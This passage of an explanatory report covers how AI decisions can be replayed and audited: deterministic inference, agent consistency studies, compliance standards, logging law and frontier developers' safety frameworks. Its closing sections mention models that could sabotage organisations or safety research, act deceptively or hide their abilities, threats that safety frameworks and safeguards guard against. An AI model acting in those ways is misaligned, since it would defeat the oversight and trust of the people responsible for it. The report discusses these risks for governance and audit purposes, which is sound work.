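The fix is to use kernels that add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a kernel can split a long sum into pieces of a fixed length instead of into a number of pieces that depends on the load. With such kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version.

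SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models, now offer the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced it for SGLang within weeks, and vLLM's *Batch invariance* describes a setting that turns it on.

Speed remained an obstacle. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needed a reproducible answer could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, and proposes running the fast version first, then checking the result and redoing it if necessary. Other researchers keep the standard kernels and control the batch. *CoRun* (2026) does this with padding and scheduling, and *BlockLock* (2026) by fixing the batch's size and shape. Xin and colleagues instead fix the choices that the software would otherwise base on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal software, against 1.67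 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. That slowdown is small enough that a company could run a gate this way all the time.

The settings don't guarantee identical results for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested four configurations of the two programs' deterministic modes. On a Llama model, three of the four gave identical scores in every comparison. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four gave some mismatched scores in every kind of test, though a mismatch doesn't necessarily change the chosen token. They also built an alternative, with a formal proof that scheduling and stored results can't affect the scores. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it was still slower than the programs' normal modes.

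A company that runs its own model can therefore get exact replays if it tests the deterministic mode on that model and keeps the same software and processors. A customer of a hosted model has to rely on the provider to do both.

### How often agents repeat their decisions

An agent that calls tools before deciding has more ways to vary. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs of agents on two invented tasks. In one, the agent investigated an alert about a transaction and chose to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further. In the other, it chose how to handle an error in financial data. The table gives the share of cases in which every run agreed:

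| Model | Runs per case | Alerts: same decision | Alerts: same tools in the same order | Data errors: same decision | Data errors: same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 66% | 94% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68% | 41% | not included | not included |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% | 84% | 26% |
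| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 44% | 64% | 20% |

Most figures cover 50 cases, but the one for Opus on data errors covers only 25. Models with eight runs per case also had more chances to disagree than those with three. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the chance that k runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight.

A model can make the same decision each time it runs but take different actions. In one case, about a negative trade price, Claude Sonnet 4 chose "quarantine" in all three runs but called the tool that escalates a case to a person only in the first. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have counted the three runs as matching.

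The study's logs have faults that would worry an auditor. They record a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software never sent that setting to Anthropic. When the parser found no valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, and the logs don't distinguish defaults from real decisions. Some of the agreement in the table may therefore be between defaults. Where the decision changed, the software also rewrote the logs with empty lists of tool results, so nobody can check whether the tools had returned different information. Khatchadourian discloses all this and has dropped a third task whose totals and labels were inconsistent.

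### The same answer and the right answer

Khatchadourian points out that a model that always gives the same wrong answer has perfect agreement. In the alerts task, another model, Granite 3.3, gave the same decision in all eight runs of every case without looking anything up.

Fixed rules can be consistently wrong. Two people working separately gave the same answers on all 150 of Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' cases. The language model Gemma matched those answers on 97.3% of cases, while OPA, Cedar and the researchers' own rule-based gate, VeriWeave, each matched them on 80%. In all 30 of their errors, the rule-based systems sent a case for review that both people would have allowed.

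The gap reflects the rules more than the engines, because the researchers deliberately wrote more cautious rules than the two people applied. No system in this comparison allowed an action that the people would have stopped. The comparison used one answer from Gemma per case, so it measures how often the model was right but not how often it would give the same answer again.

### Three ways to audit a model's verdict

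Suppose a customer asks for $800 for a lamp that arrived broken, the model judges the account credible, and the gate allows the refund. The company can prepare for an audit in three ways:

| Approach | What the auditor can repeat | What she can't repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Store the model's output | the checks on the record, and the parser's reading of the output | the model's judgement |
| Run the model again many times | a sample of the model's answers | the run that produced this verdict |
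| Let fixed rules decide on evidence | the rules' decision on the recorded evidence | the way a model or person arrived at the evidence |

Storing the output takes little space, and the record remains usable even if the model no longer exists. The company should keep the model's raw text as well as the verdict, because running the parser on that text again would reveal a default like those in Khatchadourian's logs. The auditor can also read the prompt and judge the customer's account herself.

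Running the model again shows whether the verdict was typical. Suppose the auditor sends the recorded prompt 20 times and gets "allow", the recorded verdict, 17 times and "deny" three times. The model allowed the request in 85% of runs, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is 64% to 95%. She can report that "allow" was the model's usual answer and that the customer might have been refused on another try.

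If only three of the 20 runs had returned "allow", the record could still be genuine, because an answer with a 15% chance sometimes occurs. Even 20 matches out of 20 leave some doubt, because a model that allowed the refund only 86% of the time would match in all 20 runs in about one of every 20 such 20-run tests.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and take place under conditions like the original ones. Twenty requests sent to an idle server at night may all return the same answer because the load never changes, so the auditor should spread them over a normal working day. On deterministic software one run is enough, but a matching answer doesn't show how close the model came to the opposite one. If the model uses tools, they should return the recorded results, as in a replay of fixed rules.

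The third approach gives the model a smaller role. In VeriWeave, a language model may find or summarise documents, but fixed rules make the decision. Each rule lists the types of evidence it requires, such as an approved change ticket. A formula gives every document a trust score based on features such as its source, its signature and whether it is current. A document counts only if it is of a required type and its score is high enough, so weak documents can't replace a required one, however many there are. If any required evidence is missing, the case goes to a person.

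In 60,000 artificial cases, VeriWeave gave the expected answer 98.9% of the time and never wrongly allowed an action. Without the evidence requirement, it wrongly allowed 28.7% of them. The expected answers followed the same principles as the system, so a high score was likely, but the rise in wrongly allowed actions shows how much the system depends on the evidence. To replay a decision, the company also has to record the trust formula's weights and threshold.

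Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, goes further and lets the agent carry evidence but not create it. For a software release, the process has three steps:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do. The gate returns a random identifier and a list of facts that it needs.
2. The agent asks a separate service to confirm each fact, for instance that the software passed its tests. Each service signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
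3. The gate checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, confirms that nothing is missing, and applies a Cedar policy. The policy requires, among other things, two approvals and no serious known vulnerabilities.

The agent can't forge an answer because it doesn't have the services' keys, and it can't reuse one because the identifier belongs to a single action. An auditor can check every signature and evaluate the policy again. But as Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, a signature doesn't make a fact true, and a fact can change between the check and the action.

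For the broken lamp, the delivery company could sign a statement that it had recorded damage to the parcel. A person or a model still has to judge whether the customer's account is credible. If a model makes that judgment and signs it, the rule will give the same result for "credible: yes" on every replay, but nobody can use the rules to derive the "yes" again.

### Retired models

A company can re-run a model only while the model is available. Anthropic retired both Claude models in Khatchadourian's study on 15 June 2026, 13 months after the dates in their names, and requests for them now return an error. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. A company that keeps its refund records for seven years will therefore still have most of them long after the models that decided the refunds become unavailable.

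An auditor who gets an error at least knows that the model is gone. Since 1 December 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, another model in the study, with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. An auditor who didn't know this could mistake the new model's answers for the old one's and conclude that the record is wrong if they differ from it.

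Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and OpenAI normally gives six months for its main models. A company using the model could use that time to rerun a sample of past decisions 20 times each and store the results. After retirement, OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model in some cases. Anthropic preserves its models' weights and hopes to make old models available again.

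A company that needs to re-run decisions for years is better off with a model it can download, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. It can keep the weights and their digest, but it also has to keep the serving software and suitable processors. A name such as "granite3.3_latest", which appears in Khatchadourian's records, does not reliably identify the weights, even on the company's own machines, because the same name can later refer to different ones.

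### Human approvals

When a manager approves the refund for the lamp, nobody can replay the decision, because she may remember the case or know how it turned out when the auditor asks her again. The company can still record who decided and when, which version of the written policy applied, and what was on the screen. If that included a language model's summary of the complaint, the company has to store the exact text, because a new summary might leave out something that persuaded her.

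The auditor can give the same material to a second manager who doesn't know the first one's decision. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues kept their two annotators apart in this way and hid the systems' answers from them. If the managers agree, the policy and the facts probably point to one answer. Disagreement doesn't prove that the first manager was wrong, because the policy may be vague. The annotators agreed on all of those 150 cases, but the cases were prepared scenarios, and real complaints are probably less clear.

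A record of the approval also has to include whether the action was carried out. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether approved actions go ahead and rejected ones stop. With three recent language models, seven of 300 approved tasks remained unfinished, and no rejected action went ahead. The software around the models did worse. In one set of tests, CrewAI, a framework for building agents, recorded every approval but failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause.

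Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. Of the 59 they could compare, four carried out the action after a person had clicked "Reject". Three never checked which button the person had clicked. The fourth followed its path for rejected requests, but that path set the status to "Approved".

An approval can also depend on a condition. In a banking test, a person approved a transfer only if enough money would remain in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but all four approved transfers still went ahead. Deng and colleagues therefore give each human decision a version number, a list of the actions it allows and forbids, and its conditions. For the lamp, the record might read "version 2: refund $800 to the original card, if the customer returns the lamp". The payment system could then check whether the lamp had arrived, and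 an auditor could check whether it arrived before the money moved.

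## What compliance audits require as evidence

An auditor can check a single refund by reading its record, but a compliance audit has to reach a conclusion about a whole year of refunds, far more than anyone can examine by hand. The auditor therefore tests the control, the procedure or software that should prevent or detect errors, and relies on it for the refunds she doesn't examine.

When testing controls over financial reporting, auditors of US-listed companies follow *AS 2201*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). These controls include those that prevent unauthorised use of a company's assets, so the refund gate could be one if refunds are large enough to affect the accounts.

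### Testing an automated control

The standard distinguishes a control's design from its operation. A control is well designed if running it as intended would meet its objective, and it operates effectively if it actually runs that way. If managers intended to limit refunds to $500 per order, a rule that lets the agent split an $800 refund into two of $400 has a design fault. If a server misses an update to the rule, the control has an operating fault, even if the approved rule is well designed.

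The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test from weakest evidence to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself. Replaying a decision is a way of performing the control again. An auditor has to test a control directly, because finding no errors in the accounts doesn't show that the control works.

A person may apply a rule carefully on Monday and carelessly on Friday, but software should keep working the same way until something changes. The PCAOB therefore allows "benchmarking" of fully automated controls. An auditor who tested the gate last year can rely on that test this year without repeating it, on two conditions:

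1. The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and she continues to test them.
2. She verifies that the gate has not changed since her last test, which is called the baseline.

A policy digest suits the second condition well because matching digests show that the rules are the same, byte for byte. The standard suggests reporting when the company compiled its programs, but a compilation date shows only when someone last built a program. The first condition still matters, because someone who can install rules without review may also be able to falsify the digest in the log.

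An auditor can no longer rely on the old test if the rule changes or the general controls break down. Changes outside the rule file can also end that reliance. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest and depends on an accurate table of rates. The refund gate likewise depends on the list of support agents. That list may change every day, so the auditor has to test how the company controls changes to it instead of expecting its digest to stay the same.

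A baseline also becomes outdated over time, even if no file changes. The auditor has to retest the control after a period that depends on the circumstances, such as how much harm an error could do. One reason is that the business may change. The standard describes a control that was designed only for positive amounts and stops working once credits appear as negative amounts. The per-order refund limit has this weakness because it adds the new refund to the total already refunded. If the payment system began to record a customer's extra payment of $300 as a refund of −$300, the gate would allow a refund of $800 under a limit of $500.

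### One rule with three digests in a year

Suppose the gate made 40,000 refund decisions last year, and the approved limit was $500 throughout. The decision records contain three policy digests, here cut to four characters:

| Digest | In use | Limit in the code | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3fa1 | 1 January to 14 August | $500 | 24,800 |
| c07e | 15 to 18 August | $5,000, a typing error | 400 |
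| 91bd | 19 August to 31 December | $500, with a new comment | 14,800 |

During the four days in August, the gate wrongly allowed 20 refunds of more than $500. The auditor could look for such errors in several ways:

| Procedure | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare 60 random decisions with the written policy | 60 decisions by hand | a 3% chance of finding a wrong refund |
| Replay every decision under its recorded rules | 40,000 evaluations by computer | every result matches, including the 20 wrong ones |
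| Test each version with five requests | 15 evaluations | version c07e fails at $501 |
| Rerun every decision under the approved rule | 40,000 evaluations by computer | a list of the 20 wrong refunds |

The random sample does badly because the faulty version was in use so briefly. The chance that it misses all 20 refunds is about

(1 − 60/40,000)²⁰ ≈ 0.97

The sample has a 55% chance of containing no decision from those four days. For a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong refund, the auditor would have to examine about 5,600 decisions.

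Three of the five requests could be for $499, $500 and $501, one could come from an agent that isn't on the list, and one could have no amount. If 3fa1 is also the digest she tested last year, benchmarking may cover it, which leaves ten evaluations. If a test fails, she can search the log for digest c07e and amounts above $500 to find every customer involved.

Testing each version works only if the digests in the records are correct, the other inputs are controlled and the test requests cover the right cases. It also can't reveal refunds that bypassed the gate. To look for those, the auditor has to match the payment system's refunds to the decision records.

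Whether the auditor has to test all three versions depends on what she will rely on them for. For an opinion on the company's controls as of 31 December, the PCAOB lets her test only the rule in force on that date, provided it has run long enough. If she also wants to rely on the gate when she checks the accounts for the whole year, she needs evidence that it worked throughout the year. The August fault would count as a deficiency even if nobody had asked for more than $500 in those four days, because under the standard a fault's severity depends on what could have gone wrong.

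### What the law requires companies to record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 cover how long companies keep these logs. Article 19 applies to providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and Article 26 applies to deployers, which use it. According to the appliedAI Institute's summary, deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's use, and for at least six months. In the US, the SEC's Rule 17a-4 applies to securities brokers and dealers.

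| Provision | What it requires | Minimum period | Does it require the policy version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | automatic recording of relevant events | none given | no, only events |
| Article 19 | providers keep the logs they control | six months | no |
| Article 26(6) | deployers keep the logs they control | six months | no |
| Rule 17a-4, audit-trail option | a history of every change to a required record | often three or six years, by type of record | no, only the record's own history |
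| Rule 17a-4, manuals | every revision of compliance and supervisory manuals | three years after last use | yes for the manual, but with no link to decisions |

None of the three European articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act will cover a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

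The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because customer refunds are not among the listed uses. A system that decides who gets public benefits, as Colorado's does, is much closer to those uses. The gate by itself may not be an AI system, because the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and the gate only applies rules that people wrote.

Article 12 requires logs to record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. A lawyer could argue that a new refund limit is a substantial modification, so the log would have to show when it took effect. Even then, the company would not have to link each decision to the rules applied. The article is more specific only about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Logs for those systems must include the period of use, the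 reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. These records cover parts of D and x in the formula d = E(P, D, x, n), but not P.

Until 2022, Rule 17a-4 required brokers that kept their records electronically to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. They can now choose instead to keep an audit trail that shows each change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and that allows the broker to recreate the original record. If someone changed the record of an order from 800 shares to 400, the audit trail would show the change, but not which version of the trading code had sent the order.

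### Log formats and claims of compliance

Because the law leaves so much open, a log format can't ensure compliance by itself. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a format for agents' logs and includes a checklist that matches its fields to Article 12. The checklist has several errors:

- It cites parts of Article 12 that the adopted text doesn't contain. It places the six-month minimum there, for example, although that comes from Articles 19 and 26.
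- It presents the requirements for biometric identification as if they applied to every high-risk system.
- For the "reference database", it offers the names and versions of the agent and its model, which are something else.
- For the input that led to a match, it offers a hash, from which nobody can read the input.

The draft also gives August 2026 as the start date, although Sharif published this version on 19 August, weeks after the postponement. The draft makes a reference to the policy optional, and its example uses only a version label, "payment-policy-v3.2". Sharif recommends storing a hash of the agent's configuration at the start of each session, which would identify the rules if the company counts them as part of the configuration. But because the format forbids raw inputs in the log, a company that completed every mandatory field would still have to keep those inputs in a separate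 system to replay any decision.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) also relates a record format to Article 12 and other rules, but states that this is not a claim of compliance. The format requires a list of the policies that govern each action, although the list may be empty. Emirdag also says Article 12 requires "tamper-resistant logging", but the article doesn't require this.

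### The Houston teachers' scores

Decisions that nobody can reproduce can get an organisation into trouble in other areas of law. Houston's school district used a private company's estimates of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. The company, SAS, kept its formulas and software secret even from the district, which did not check the estimates. The teachers' expert saw more of the code than any teacher could have, but still could not reproduce the estimates.

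Correcting an error would also have been difficult. The district told teachers that changing one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score. D therefore included data about other teachers' pupils, so a replay would have needed more than a complete record of one teacher's own data.

The teachers and their union sued the district, which asked a federal court in Texas for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial (*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, 2017). The judge refused on one claim, that the district had violated the teachers' right to procedural due process. This is the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is entitled to, here a job. On the evidence so far, the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct.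 The judge ruled for the district on the other claims, including that the scores were too poor a measure to be a rational basis for decisions about their jobs.

The court only allowed the procedural claim to continue to trial. It did not find that any score was wrong or order SAS to reveal its software. The two sides settled in October 2017, before the trial took place, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

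The ruling doesn't bind other courts. The right to due process applies against public bodies, so a customer who was refused a refund could not use it against a company. But a benefits agency that can't show a claimant which rules and data led to a denial may face the same argument.

### One claim and five states of evidence

In Houston, the dispute came first and the search for evidence second. Zhao recommends the reverse order. A claim about an agent is auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone reads the records:

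1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records that will settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "A person approves every external email" does not specify a period or a policy version. In the example of a firm whose agent sends emails, Zhao therefore narrows it to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with policy P-7, version 3. That version requires the agent to have a grant from the firm's authorisation server for each such email. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email.

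The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao works through five states of the evidence:

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | the claim is undecidable, because a configuration doesn't show what the agent sent |
| B | the server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, the mail gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15, and the agent's log agrees with both | this email complied |
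| C | the agent's log has a confirmation from its chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant | this email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | the agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | undecidable for this email |
| E | the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four | undecidable for the fourth email, which a person using the same account may have sent |

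One email sent without a grant is enough to contradict the claim. To support it, the auditor would have to match every email in the gateway's log to a grant and know that no email could bypass the gateway. In state D, she should report the lost log as a record-keeping fault, but she can't report a violation of P-7 because the grant may have existed.

The finding in state C depends on the policy version. If version 2 had accepted a confirmation in the chat window, the same email would have complied. An auditor who knew only that "policy P-7" applied could not reach a verdict. Zhao identifies the version only by number, so the firm would also need a digest of that version's text.

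The agent's own log is weak proof of authorisation, partly because a confirmation shows only that the chat window recorded a click under someone's account, not that the person approved this recipient and attachment. For the $800 refund, a manager's "OK" in the agent's chat would have the same weakness, whereas an approval in a separate system could name the order and the amount.

The log may also omit actions. Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, both with valid grants. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent a third email without a grant and left it out. An auditor who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the third email was sent, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it wasn't, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't change this. Zhao turns this argument into a proof, assuming that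 parties such as the mail gateway keep accurate records that the agent and its operators can't alter. The March example is invented for teaching, and nobody has yet tested the method on real audits.

### When the records are complete and the policy is poor

A company can pass this kind of audit with a bad policy. P-7 would let a careless employee approve a batch of confidential files for a newspaper, and every record would be in order. Emirdag acknowledges that evidence in the proposed format doesn't show whether an action was correct or legal. The design test in AS 2201 goes a little further, because it checks whether a control meets its objective. But that objective is reliable accounts, and a company can keep reliable accounts under a refund rule that treats customers badly. A clean audit may even keep a bad rule in place if managers take it as approval of the rule.

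Good records help reviewers find the rule at fault. Suppose the refund policy denies any refund requested more than 30 days after the order, and parcels to Alaska take five weeks. When a customer there complains, the decision record identifies the rule and its version. A reviewer can then find everyone denied a refund under that rule, see who approved the rule, and test a corrected version on the same requests. If the log contained only "deny, refund policy v3", the company might blame the agent or treat the complaint as a single mistake.

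This reply is right only if someone examines the results as well as the records. In the Alaska case, the reviewer also needs to know where each customer lives and when the parcel arrived. The rule uses neither fact, so a company that keeps only what a replay requires will have erased both. It could keep the region and delivery time without the customer's name or address, which would be enough to show that the rule denies nearly every refund in Alaska.

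## AI developers' safety frameworks and release decisions

An AI company makes only a few decisions a year about whether to release a new model, but each is much larger than the thousands of decisions a refund gate makes every day. Many leading developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if a model has them. A framework is a written policy like the one on refunds, except that nobody turns it into code. There are therefore no errors in translating it into code, but people have to interpret the text afresh for each model.

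### A gate made of people

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, shows what a framework contains. Version 3.4 lists four capability thresholds. A model could cross one by:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts whom a team would need to develop new ones
- having enough access and autonomy inside important organisations that its sabotage could make a later catastrophe more likely
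- automating or dramatically accelerating research, above all research on AI.

For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models and explains whether their benefits justify it.

Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". In the formula d = E(P, D, x, n), P is the framework, x is the model, D includes the test results, and E is a small group of people reading prose. An auditor can't rerun their judgment.

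A reviewer can check some parts of a framework mechanically. An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that it once finished them three days late. Anyone with the policy and the dates would reach the same finding. It is harder to check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

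### Three frameworks and their versions

The other two leading frameworks are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Latest version found | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Numbered or dated versions found | 9 | 2 | 4 |

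Anthropic keeps the most detailed policy history. Its policy requires the company to publish each update by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a change log. When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still current, and the recent versions came with redlines (copies that mark every change). The files' web addresses end in 40 hexadecimal characters, the length of a SHA-1 hash. If these are hashes of the files, an auditor could check a saved copy by comparing its hash with the one in the address.

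Google DeepMind lists the four versions of its safety framework with their dates. ConductAtlas, a commercial monitoring service, publishes a SHA-256 digest of the framework, but computes it from text that its own software extracted. Someone who hashes Google DeepMind's PDF will get a different value, and someone who extracts the text with another program might too.

AGORA, an outside archive, holds the beta version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI (2023) issued in December 2023. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". A statement that OpenAI followed "its framework" could now refer to either document.

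A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* introduces the model's risk classification as made "under our Preparedness Framework", without giving a version number there. In an August 2026 notice about another model, OpenAI used the same phrase with a link. Like a software tag, a link doesn't fix the version, because OpenAI could publish a new one at the same address.

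Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more helpful because it has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report, including two revised thresholds. FutureSearch reports that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both critical capability levels (CCLs) for automating AI research as "CCL not reached". A reader needs the right version of the framework to know what those levels mean. Version 3.1 merged the sections on misalignment and AI research, according to the critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which also calls the new governance section thin.

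### Anthropic's revisions in 2026

The label "RSP v3" already covers five versions, 3.0 to 3.4. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the policy's basic promise. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time.

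The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard alone, reasoning that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It kept narrower commitments to delay, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

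If a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready, and a rival with weak safeguards already has an equally capable model, versions 2.2 and 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) could both let Anthropic go ahead on the grounds that its own model would add little to the existing risk. Under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic could decide to lower the required safeguards, but it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's leaders decide whether the argument justifies the release. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in Anthropic's governance, must also approve. The claim that a release "complies with the RSP" could therefore be true under version 3.4 but false under version 2.2 if Anthropic hadn't first lowered the required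 safeguards.

Smaller edits can matter too. Version 3.0 described a threshold at which AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Thirty-seven days later, version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. Version 3.4 added that steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be much slower without AI.

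The policy illustrates a doubling with a baseline of ninefold growth a year, in a measure that combines computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. Two years of that growth in one year would be 9² = 81-fold. If f is the factor by which progress has accelerated, the yearly growth is

g = 9ᶠ

In August, Anthropic put the factor at less than 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the evaluation organisation METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold, a difference that measurements of AI progress are probably too rough to detect.

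The policy also requires a judgement about whether automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, which no formula can provide. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". Knowing the exact version and seeing the private figures narrowed the disagreement but did not end it.

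In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that the model did not meet the threshold. On 10 November, it stated in a filing for investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy covers acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects.

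Version 3.4 requires a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold only through models it expects to build, the two statements leave it unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models later that month so that safety and security measures could keep up. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when no clause requires it. A record of the pause would therefore have to show whether a clause required it or the company's leaders chose it.

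### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, to write, implement and publish a framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. They must review it at least once a year. After a "material modification", which the law doesn't define, as DLA Piper (2025) notes, they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. If a developer changed its framework on the first of the month, released a model on the third and published the new text on the thirtieth, the public would judge the release by an outdated text for almost four weeks.

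New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to Davis Polk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the final version as close to California's law in many respects.

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give each update of their framework a version number, a date and a changelog that explains the change. They give the full text to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

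These duties to publish changes don't link a release to a particular version. The legally relevant document may also differ from the one people usually quote. Anthropic states in the RSP that it deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly for the same law.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework and therefore broken SB 53.

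According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that this was a misreading and that the safeguards are needed only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. But it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

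| Reading | High cyber capability alone | High cyber capability and long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | safeguards required | safeguards required |
| OpenAI | safeguards not required | safeguards required |

Version 2 of the framework was almost ten months old at the time. A judge could use its digest to confirm that both sides were quoting the same sentence, but the digest would be consistent with either row of the table. OpenAI's framework could stay in use for months without anyone having to choose a meaning in public, whereas an engineer coding the refund policy had to settle such questions before the code could run.

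OpenAI gave its explanation alongside the model, so it is weak evidence of what the company meant in April 2025. A memo written before the model was tested, with a date that an outsider could verify, would be much stronger evidence. The admitted ambiguity also makes it harder for the Midas Project to show a clear breach and for OpenAI to show clear compliance. Even if OpenAI's reading is accepted, someone still has to show from test results that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

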